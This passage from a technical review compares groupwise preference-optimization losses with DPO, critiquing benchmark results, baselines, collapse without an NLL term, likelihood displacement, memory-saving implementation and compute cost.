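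### Several rounds, and the claim of 17.5%

The third set of MPO experiments splits the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and trains in three rounds, with new responses from the latest model in each. The comparison is with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024). SPPO estimates how often each response would beat the model's other responses, then trains the model so that the log-ratio of each response matches that estimate. The length-controlled win rates are:

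| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Mistral, MPO | 26.0 | 28.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama, SPPO | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama, MPO | 44.6 | 49.0 | 53.8 |

The SPPO rows come from Wu and colleagues' paper, which also used PairRM, so this comparison has the same fault as the on-policy one. It also has a second fault, because SPPO's loss differs from DPO's in more than the number of responses. On Llama, MPO was already 12.8 points ahead after the first round, and the next two rounds added only 2.1. A better scorer would explain this pattern at least as well as a better loss would.

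The abstract claims an improvement of up to about 17.5% in length-controlled win rate over the best earlier method. This figure is relative, not in percentage points. None of the paper's tables gives exactly this result. The closest match is the third round on Mistral, where 33.42 is 17.1% higher than 28.53. 17.5% also isn't the largest relative gain, since MPO's third-round score on Llama is 39% higher than SPPO's. If the claim refers to the Mistral result, it compares two methods whose labels came from different models.

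### From two responses to eight

One on-policy experiment avoids copied baselines. Gupta and colleagues train Llama 3 8B Instruct with MPO on two to eight responses per prompt, and their chart shows AlpacaEval 2 results improving steadily as the number of responses increases. MPO with two responses is the same as DPO, so the two-response result is a pairwise baseline that uses the same reward model as the larger groups.

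Even so, a larger pool changes the score gap between chosen and rejected responses as well as the loss. If reward scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. When a developer splits eight responses in half, the average score of the top four exceeds that of the bottom four by 1.45 standard deviations. The best and worst of the eight differ by 2.85. Generating more responses therefore widens the gap for any method, and most for DPO on the extreme pair. The curve shows that eight responses are more useful than two, but not that a groupwise loss is the best way to use them.

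### The same data for five losses

Leng and colleagues designed their experiments to hold the data fixed. They took prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open dataset released with the Olmo 3 models, and generated responses with sixteen models, ranging from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to gpt-oss with 120 billion. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored all the responses. The highest-scoring responses became the chosen set and the lowest-scoring ones the rejected set. The researchers dropped any prompt for which the two sets' scores overlapped at the boundary, then discarded the scores.

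The researchers trained three models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B trained on eight chosen and eight rejected responses per prompt, and Olmo 3.1 32B on four of each. Every method ran for 1,139 steps with the same learning rate and NLL term. For the two smaller models, they tried four values of $\beta$ with each loss. The DPO baseline drew one chosen and one rejected response at random from the sets.

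The table gives the average over fifteen benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and instruction-following. Gemma's average covers only thirteen because its scores on two mathematics competitions were too low to be meaningful.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
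| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Set-sum (MPO) | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| One-against-all | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Every groupwise loss beats DPO by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the 7B model and by 1.0 to 3.1 points on the 32B model. On the 4B model, one groupwise loss ties with DPO and the other three do worse. Leng and colleagues write that groupwise variants "consistently outperform" single-pair DPO, but this is not true of their 4B model.

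Groupwise training improves on DPO mainly in mathematics. On the 32B model, the groupwise losses raise the mathematics average from DPO's 52.8 to between 57.7 and 59.8. On the other nine benchmarks, DPO averages 59.0, and only all-pairs does better, with 59.5. On the 7B model, the groupwise losses score 4.6 to 6.1 points above DPO in mathematics, and from 0.1 points below it to 2.0 points above it on the other benchmarks.

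Within mathematics, the 32B model's gains come mostly from the hardest competitions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model solves 32.1% of problems when trained with DPO and 40.8% to 46.7% when trained with the groupwise losses. The groupwise losses lead by about 3 to 4 points on MATH-500, but all four are slightly behind DPO on Minerva, a set of university science problems. The AIME has only thirty problems a year, so a few problems can noticeably change the average.

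The researchers also used mathematics scores to choose which version of each model to report. They tested every run on the mathematics benchmarks every 100 steps, then reported either the version with the highest mathematics score or the final one, whichever was better. They applied this rule to DPO as well, so it doesn't explain the gap by itself. But it makes the mathematics scores somewhat optimistic, and the researchers may have passed over versions that were better at other things. The results also have no error bars.

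The groupwise losses also train on up to eight times as many responses per step as DPO, and their NLL term covers up to eight chosen responses instead of one. More fine-tuning on good answers can't fully explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached just 42.7 on the 7B model. But no run trained DPO on as many responses, for example by drawing a new random pair from each group in each of eight passes. The comparison therefore shows the gain from using the whole group for a fixed number of steps, not for a fixed amount of computation.

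### Does the choice of loss matter?

The four groupwise losses differ far less in score than their gradients would suggest. The gap between the best and the worst is 1.0 point on the 4B model, 1.1 on the 7B and 2.1 on the 32B. Their ranking also changes between models, with all-pairs last on the 4B and first on the other two.

Set-sum comes second every time. Its gradient gives little weight to chosen responses that have fallen behind, but these results show no harm from this. The NLL term is a likely reason, because it raises the likelihood of every chosen response regardless of the others' scores. Training also starts with equal scores, when all four losses push in the same direction.

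The value of $\beta$ matters more than the choice of loss. On the 7B model, one-against-all falls from 50.9 at $\beta = 2$ to 43.8 at $\beta = 15$. Set-sum peaks at 51.7 with $\beta = 5$ and drops to 44.9 at $\beta = 15$. Mean-margin climbs from 49.8 to 51.2 over the same range. A developer who copied $\beta$ from one loss to another could lose several points and blame the loss. Mean-margin's low score on the 32B model deserves some caution because Leng and colleagues trained that model only at $\beta = 2$, the worst of the four values for mean-margin on the 7B model.

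Part of the drop at high $\beta$ comes from a single benchmark, a collection of reasoning puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard. Set-sum's score on it falls from 73.6 at $\beta = 5$ to 41.2 at $\beta = 10$, while its scores on two other reasoning tests barely change. Such a sudden fall looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected format than a loss of reasoning ability.

### Against the best and worst pair

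Random pairs are a weak baseline. The reward model has already scored every response, so a developer who wants only one pair can take the best and the worst. Leng and colleagues tested this only at $\beta = 2$, but their main table reports the best result across four values of $\beta$ for the 4B and 7B models. The next table therefore compares every method at $\beta = 2$, using the results in their appendix.

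| Method, $\beta = 2$ | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 31.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best and worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 49.8 | 57.5 |
| Set-sum (MPO) | 30.3 | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 30.9 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| One-against-all | 29.6 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Pairing the best response with the worst adds about two points on the two larger models, which is most of what groups seemed to add. All-pairs still leads this best-worst pair by 1.5 points on the 7B model and 1.2 on the 32B, and set-sum leads it by 0.7 and 0.4. One-against-all ties it on the 32B model, and mean-margin trails it on both. On the 4B model, the best-worst pair beats three of the four groupwise losses. On average, the four groupwise losses score 1.0 point below the best-worst pair on the 4B model, 0.5 above it on the 7B and 0.2 above it on the 32B.

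Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap narrows but maintain that their conclusion is unchanged. The results support that conclusion for all-pairs on the larger models, but not for groupwise training in general. The 4B comparison might look different at another $\beta$, since three of the groupwise losses do better on that model at higher values, but the researchers did not run the best and worst pair at those values.

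The best and worst pair has an advantage because it uses the reward scores to pick its two responses, while the groupwise losses use the scores only to form the sets. The comparison is fair in practice, because a developer who can form the sets has the scores. When responses are labeled only right or wrong, none can be picked as the best, so DPO has to use random pairs. Groups should have their clearest advantage in that case.

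Another team found similar results. In the GraphDPO experiments, Liu, Sun and colleagues compared set-sum on eight responses with DPO on the best and worst of them. Set-sum scored 2.9 points higher on GSM8K and 1.8 points higher on MATH-500, where answers are either right or wrong. It scored 0.7 points lower on the APPS programming tasks, where pass rates give a finer ranking.

### How many responses are enough?

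Leng and colleagues also varied the group size on the 7B model. With one chosen and one rejected response, all four losses reduce to DPO, so the first column of this table gives results for random-pair DPO at the same $\beta$ as the rest of the row.

| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs, $\beta = 2$ | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| One-against-all, $\beta = 2$ | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
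| Set-sum, $\beta = 5$ | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Mean-margin, $\beta = 15$ | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |

All-pairs and one-against-all achieve most of their gain with groups of four responses and nearly all of it with eight. Going from eight to sixteen raises all-pairs by 0.3 points and lowers one-against-all by 0.9. Leng and colleagues attribute the plateau to diminishing returns and extra noise.

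The rows for set-sum and mean-margin are steeper, partly because each uses the $\beta$ that worked best with sixteen responses, which is a poor choice for small groups. With two responses, DPO scores 43.3 at $\beta = 15$ but 48.5 at $\beta = 2$. Mean-margin's total gain from sixteen responses is therefore 2.7 points over well-tuned DPO, not 7.9. BIG-Bench Hard also distorts the mean-margin row. The score on it jumps from about 50 to about 72 between four and eight responses, which accounts for roughly a third of the improvement in the average at that step.

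A plateau is unsurprising for all-pairs, because extra responses to the same prompt don't reduce the noise from the choice of prompts.

### Answers that are right or wrong

In their online experiment, Leng and colleagues train Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the DAPO-Math-17k dataset. The model generates eight answers to each problem. The correct answers form the chosen set, and the incorrect answers form the rejected set. All losses use $\beta = 5$.

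With the NLL term, DPO on random pairs averages 45.7 on six mathematics benchmarks. All-pairs scores 46.6, one-against-all 47.3, and set-sum and mean-margin 47.6 each. Training on the correct answers alone gives 43.1. (The next section takes up what happens without the NLL term.)

The lead of 0.9 to 1.9 points is smaller than the lead on the offline 7B model, although random pairs are the natural baseline here. The gain also varies by benchmark. The groupwise losses beat DPO by 4 to 7 points on the 2023 AMC competition problems, but three of the four score below DPO's 85.4 on MATH-500. The researchers tested each model every five steps over 100 steps and reported its highest score on these same benchmarks, so each figure is the best of about twenty scores.

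This experiment is also a second test of set-sum against one-against-all on right-or-wrong labels. In the GraphDPO results, one-against-all was ahead by more than two points on two benchmarks, but here set-sum is ahead by 0.3. Together, the two experiments give no good reason to prefer either loss for mathematics.

### Reversed questions

*DGPO* (2026) applies a groupwise loss to reasoning problems. A language model writes a reversed version of each of 817 mathematics problems. For example, if the original problem is to find the mean of all three-digit palindromes, a reversed one is to find their sum given the mean. Another model then writes three solutions to each problem. The chosen set for a problem contains its own three solutions, and the rejected set contains the solutions to its reversed version.

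The loss resembles set-sum because it adds up the strengths within each set and applies the logistic function to the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. It has no reference model, and it gives each response an extra weight from the consistency head, a small added network that estimates whether the response fits the question.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this training raises average accuracy over five benchmarks from 22.0% to 24.7%. Three pairwise methods reach between 22.1% and 22.9%. Almost all of the difference comes from the AIME of 2025, where the groupwise model solves 10% of the problems, or three out of thirty, and the others solve none. Without the AIME, its average is 28.4%, and the pairwise method β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training, averages 28.6%. Over three training runs, the AIME score averages 6.7%, with a reported standard deviation of 11.1 points. (Runs of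 3.3%, 6.7% and 10% would have a variance of 11.1, so the paper may have printed the variance by mistake.)

The comparison with ordinary DPO looks more impressive, but DPO is a weak baseline here because it made the model worse. The starting model, fine-tuned on original and reversed problems, scored 23.1%. DPO lowered the score to 20.4%, while the groupwise method raised it to 25.3%.

An ablation in *DGPO* gives more direct evidence about groups. Without the consistency head, the groupwise loss scores 21.8%, slightly below the untrained model. Any improvement therefore depends on the head, not on comparing sets. This may be because the rejected responses are mostly correct solutions to a different question, so a model can recognise them as off-topic without judging the mathematics.

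### Groups of answers about pictures

The gains look larger in a study of models that answer questions about images. In *SMPRO*, Swetha, Meng and colleagues rank groups of responses without a human or AI judge. Their model writes three descriptions each of the original picture, a version with added noise and a version with heavy noise. They assume that any description of a clearer picture is better than any description of a noisier one.

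Swetha and colleagues compute the loss with a differentiable sorting network. It repeatedly compares neighbouring responses and swaps them partially instead of fully, so that training can follow the gradient. The network outputs the probability that each response lands in each position, and the loss is lower when the model puts each group in the right range of positions. This is closer to a clean split with several tiers than to set-sum. They state that the loss reduces to DPO for a single pair, but the match is approximate because their swap function uses an arctangent instead of the logistic function.

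The baseline is SeVa, which also adds noise to pictures to create rejected answers but trains on single pairs with DPO. Both methods start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-OneVision.

| | Starting model | SeVa (pairs) | SMPRO (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, cognition (out of 800) | 418 | 424.6 | 452 |
| MMBench | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MMStar | 61.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-W | 90.7 | 90.4 | 94.6 |
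| AI2D | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

The groupwise method wins on every row, but the table compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from grouping. Unlike SeVa, the groupwise method also asks for explanations in its prompts, which made the answers more varied, and it uses two levels of noise and a penalty that keeps the chosen answers close to the reference model.

An ablation on a model with 0.5 billion parameters is more informative. Training with three answers in the top group and six in the bottom one gave an MME cognition score of 238, slightly below the untrained model's 240. Training with three groups of three gave 254. Both settings use nine answers, so the gain came with the third tier, not with more responses. Smaller three-tier sets also beat the two-way split: the score was 243 with one answer in the top group and two in each of the others, and 247 with two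 in each group. Swetha and colleagues report only one score for each setting, and the differences are small on a scale of 800. Still, dividing answers only into chosen and rejected, as set-sum and its relatives do, brought no improvement on this test.

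## Why can groupwise training collapse, and what does it cost?

A groupwise loss can keep falling while the model gets worse. Before preference training, Leng and colleagues' Olmo 3 7B model averaged 39.0 on fifteen benchmarks. After 1,139 steps with the mean-margin loss and no NLL term, it averaged 2.1 and scored zero on thirteen of the benchmarks. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so it can fall while every response in the group becomes less likely.

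### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good texts, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They studied pairwise training, and their simplest experiment used DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the model OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

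A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model stores a vector for each token and gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors align better with its vector for the current context. Suppose the token vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. Training that raises "No" relative to "Never" moves the context vector in the positive direction, and "Yes" is further in that direction than either. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, a small step changes their log-probabilities in proportion to −1.35, −0.35 and +3.65. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but both become less likely while "Yes" becomes more likely.

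For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal vectors over all positions in each response. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the two sums, their similarity score is

$$H_w\cdot H_l - H_w\cdot H_w.$$

This has the same form as the earlier condition for a chosen response to lose probability, $g_w\cdot g_l > g_w\cdot g_w$, with internal vectors in place of gradients. To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in similarity. Chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability when the score was low. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

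When the same team trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Each model had written two responses per request, and for over 70% of requests both were refusals, so training often favoured one refusal over another. Groupwise training could cause the same problem. If seven of eight responses are refusals and the developer marks the bottom four as rejected, at least three of the rejected responses are refusals.

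Lost probability can also collect on whatever was already most likely under the model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, following Ren and Sutherland. It comes from the softmax, which turns the network's raw token outputs into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises the raw outputs of all other tokens, each in proportion to its own probability.

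Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and training pushes down the last one. A step of size 1 changes them to 0.71, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.01. The leading token gained 0.11, but only 0.04 of that came from the rejected token. The other 0.08 (figures are rounded) came from the two middle tokens, which the label did not concern. The effect on the other tokens would be nearly the same if the rejected token's probability were already close to zero, so training can keep concentrating the distribution long after there is any benefit in making the rejected text less likely.

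Where the chosen and rejected texts still share the same opening, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect. The cancellation is no longer exact after they diverge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the eventual decline in the probability of chosen responses under DPO to these large downward pushes on unlikely text. In an experiment on the small model Pythia-410M, *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and 26.35 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output. The gap between chosen and rejected widened by 14.45, but the chosen responses became about 150,000 times less likely.

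A fall in log-probability isn't always a sign of trouble. Over responses sampled from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. In the first section's toy example, the log-ratios of the best possible model were 0.380 and −0.620, which average −0.12. *MaPPO* (2025) says Rafailov and colleagues concluded from this fact that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen responses. That follows only if the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model. In the toy example, the better response gained probability even though the average log-ratio was negative.

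### Training without the NLL term

Leng and colleagues trained each loss with and without the NLL term, and the term largely prevented the fall in chosen scores mentioned earlier. The next table gives benchmark averages at $\beta = 2$. The early figures come from the checkpoint with the best mathematics score, and the others come from the last step.

| Loss | Olmo 7B, best checkpoint, no NLL | Olmo 7B, last step, no NLL | Olmo 7B, last step, with NLL | Gemma 4B, last step, no NLL | Gemma 4B, last step, with NLL |
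|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 45.8 (step 1,100) | 45.6 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| Mean-margin | 42.2 (step 200) | 2.1 | 47.8 | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| Set-sum | 42.7 (step 300) | 4.5 | 51.2 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| One-against-all | 46.1 (step 300) | 8.8 | 50.0 | 16.4 | 28.9 |
| All-pairs | 45.7 (step 300) | 11.3 | 52.0 | 17.5 | 30.2 |

On the 7B model, all four groupwise losses brought early gains and then collapsed, while DPO did not. Even at their best checkpoints, the groupwise losses were at most 0.3 points ahead of DPO, so the advantage of groups on this model depends on the NLL term. On the 4B model, every method without the NLL term, including DPO, finished below the untrained model's score of 27.9.

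Mean-margin fell furthest on both models, which fits the squeezing explanation. It pushes all rejected responses down equally, however unlikely they have become, while the other losses push less on those whose strength has already fallen. But a response's strength only measures how its probability has changed since training began. A rejected response that was already very unlikely under the reference model still starts with a strength of 1 and gets the full initial push. The offline data probably contained many such responses, because sixteen different models wrote the responses in it.

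*Gradient-Gated DPO* recommends weakening the downward push on a rejected response once its absolute probability is very low. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient stays too large even though the loss is already small.

The online experiment on mathematics shows smaller losses from leaving out the term. These are averages over six benchmarks:

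| Loss | Without NLL | With NLL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Mean-margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Set-sum | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| One-against-all | 44.1 | 47.3 |

Here the groupwise losses beat DPO with or without the term. But each figure is the highest score from its run, so it would not reveal a collapse later in training. Squeezing should also be less of a problem in online training, because the model writes new responses as it learns. Once it rarely makes a certain mistake, that mistake rarely appears in the rejected set.

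### Do more rejected responses make collapse more likely?

At the start of training with sets of equal size, the total downward push on the rejected responses is 0.5 under set-sum, all-pairs and mean-margin, whether the group contains two responses or sixteen. A larger rejected set therefore divides the same push among more responses. Under one-against-all, however, the total rises from 0.5 with one response on each side to 0.89 with eight on each side.

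The collapse of all-pairs is the most puzzling, because for the same model and groups its gradient equals the average gradient of random-pair DPO, which did not collapse. The optimizer may explain the difference. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Random pairs make gradients noisier, which increases their typical size without changing their average, so DPO moves less per step in the average direction. All-pairs would then reach the point of collapse sooner. If this is right, DPO would also collapse with longer training, and a lower learning rate or fewer steps would prevent collapse under the groupwise losses. Leng and colleagues' experiments don't test either prediction.

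They also varied the group size only with the NLL term on, so they did not measure how the number of rejected responses affects collapse. Razin and colleagues cite a related observation that training on more pairs made displacement worse, and they prove that extra pairs from other prompts can lower a chosen response's probability even when those pairs express different preferences.

Gupta and colleagues use no NLL term in their MPO loss and report no collapse, possibly because they stopped training early enough. One pass over UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts takes about 500 steps at their batch size of 128, and their offline learning rates were about half those of Leng and colleagues. They present MPO's wide gap between chosen and rejected scores as an advantage, but the Pythia experiment shows that this gap can widen without chosen responses becoming more likely.

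### What the NLL term teaches

The NLL term prevents collapse by training the model to imitate the chosen responses, which also changes what the model learns. Leng and colleagues give the term a weight of 1 and average log-probabilities over tokens. For a single pair with $\beta = 2$, the preference loss initially pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability with a weight of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the same as the NLL term. By the time the implied probability that the chosen response wins reaches 0.95, the preference loss's weight has dropped to 0.1 while the NLL term's is still 1, so late in training the model is mostly learning to imitate.

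Imitation alone has mixed effects. Fine-tuning the 7B model only on chosen responses raised its mathematics average from 32.0 to 40.4, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 80.6 to 73.4. The 4B and 32B models also got worse at IFEval. DPO with the NLL term raised the 7B model's IFEval score to 83.4, so the comparison with rejected responses seems to counteract the harm that imitation does to instruction following.

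The term also makes errors in the chosen set more costly. It raises even the overrated responses that set-sum would mostly leave behind.

Another option is to remove troublesome comparisons. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that an NLL term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but that training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar (adjusted for length) raised it more. A developer using groups could leave out the rejected responses most similar to chosen ones and keep the rest of the group. This would need separate testing, since these near-misses may also be the most useful for teaching a model to avoid subtle errors.

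### Fitting a group into memory

Training software normally stores a network's intermediate results, called activations, until backpropagation has used them to compute the gradient. In a groupwise loss, the gradient for each response's score depends on the scores of other responses, so a plain implementation processes the whole group together and keeps every response's activations until it has computed the loss.

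Leng and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens for a prompt and 8,192 for a response. At these limits, a pair contains 20,480 tokens and a group of sixteen contains 163,840. The plain implementations of the groupwise losses ran out of memory in their main experiments, which used graphics processors with 80 GB each. Their remedy processes the group in two passes:

1. The model computes the log-probability of every response without storing activations. Together with the reference model's log-probabilities, this gives all the scores.
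2. The program computes one coefficient per response, $c_i = \partial L/\partial s(i)$, from the group's scores. This is minus the push for a chosen response and plus the push for a rejected one.
3. The program treats these coefficients as fixed numbers. It runs the model on one response again, this time with activations, backpropagates $c_i\,s(i)$, and frees the memory before moving to the next response.
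4. After adding up the gradients from the whole batch, the optimizer updates the parameters.

The chain rule shows why this gives the right gradient. The loss depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ only through the scores, so

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial s(i)}\,\nabla_\theta s(i) = \sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta s(i) = \nabla_\theta \sum_i c_i\,s(i).$$

The last step holds because the program treats each $c_i$ as a constant. In the running example, the set-sum coefficients for A, B, C and D are −0.300, −0.075, 0.250 and 0.125. The weighted sum of the scores is about −0.24 and the set-sum loss is 0.47, but their gradients are identical. The gradients match only at the current parameters, so the program recomputes the coefficients before every update. The second derivatives differ, which matters only for optimizers that use them. The NLL term needs no special treatment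 because it is already a separate sum over responses.

In practice, rounding makes the two implementations' gradients differ slightly. Leng and colleagues compared them on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using random tokens in groups of two to eight. On the first step, the lowest cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.96 and most were above 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The differences did not grow steadily with group size.

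All-pairs can also avoid the memory problem by processing one pair at a time, but each response then goes through the model once for every pair it belongs to. For a group of $G$ responses, half chosen and half rejected, let $C$ be the cost of processing one response:

| Implementation of all-pairs | Growth in time | Responses processed with activations, $G = 16$ | Smallest number held in memory at once |
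|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $GC + G^2$ | 16 | 16 |
| One pair at a time | $G^2C$ | 128 | 2 |
| Two passes | $GC + G^2$ | 16, after 16 without activations | 1 |

The separate $G^2$ term covers simple arithmetic on scores, which takes negligible compute compared with running the model. Set-sum, one-against-all and mean-margin can't use the pair-by-pair method because their losses are not sums over pairs.

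Measurements on a single H100 GPU agreed with these estimates for both the 4B and 7B models. The plain implementation used more memory as the group grew, until groups with more or longer responses no longer fit. The pair-by-pair method used a stable amount of memory but was slow. The two-pass method kept memory nearly constant and was much faster than the pair-by-pair method, though slightly slower than the plain one when both fit in memory. These memory figures exclude the model's parameters and the optimizer's stored values, which take up the same amount of memory under the two-pass method.

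As a rule of thumb, backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. These tests also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing fewer activations and recomputing the rest. The plain method therefore takes roughly as much computation as four forward passes per response, and the extra scoring pass increases that by about a quarter.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

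Gupta and colleagues compared MPO with DPO on Mistral 7B after equal amounts of training time. MPO had higher raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at every time point they checked. Comparing the methods at equal training time is fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of steps, because an MPO step takes longer. MPO uses four responses per prompt instead of two, so DPO can process about twice as many prompts in the same time.

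Besides training, the on-policy pipeline has to generate and score five responses for each of 64,000 prompts, or 320,000 in total. Whether this counts as extra work for MPO depends on the baseline. DPO on the best and worst of five responses needs the same 320,000, so MPO adds only training time. DPO on two random responses needs only 128,000, and the compute saved could be used for more prompts or longer training.

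Generation can take more hardware than training. In their online experiment, Leng and colleagues used 16 processors to generate responses and 8 to train the model. Once a model has generated eight answers to a problem, training on all of them takes relatively little extra compute, and discarding six to form a pair saves only part of that. A program can also check mathematics answers with little compute, while other tasks may need a large reward model or human judges.

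The offline data also required generating a large number of responses. At 128 prompts per step, 1,139 steps use about 146,000 prompts, or 2.3 million responses in groups of sixteen, not counting those the researchers generated and then dropped. Leng and colleagues' comparison at equal numbers of steps doesn't account for generating these responses or for the extra training time.
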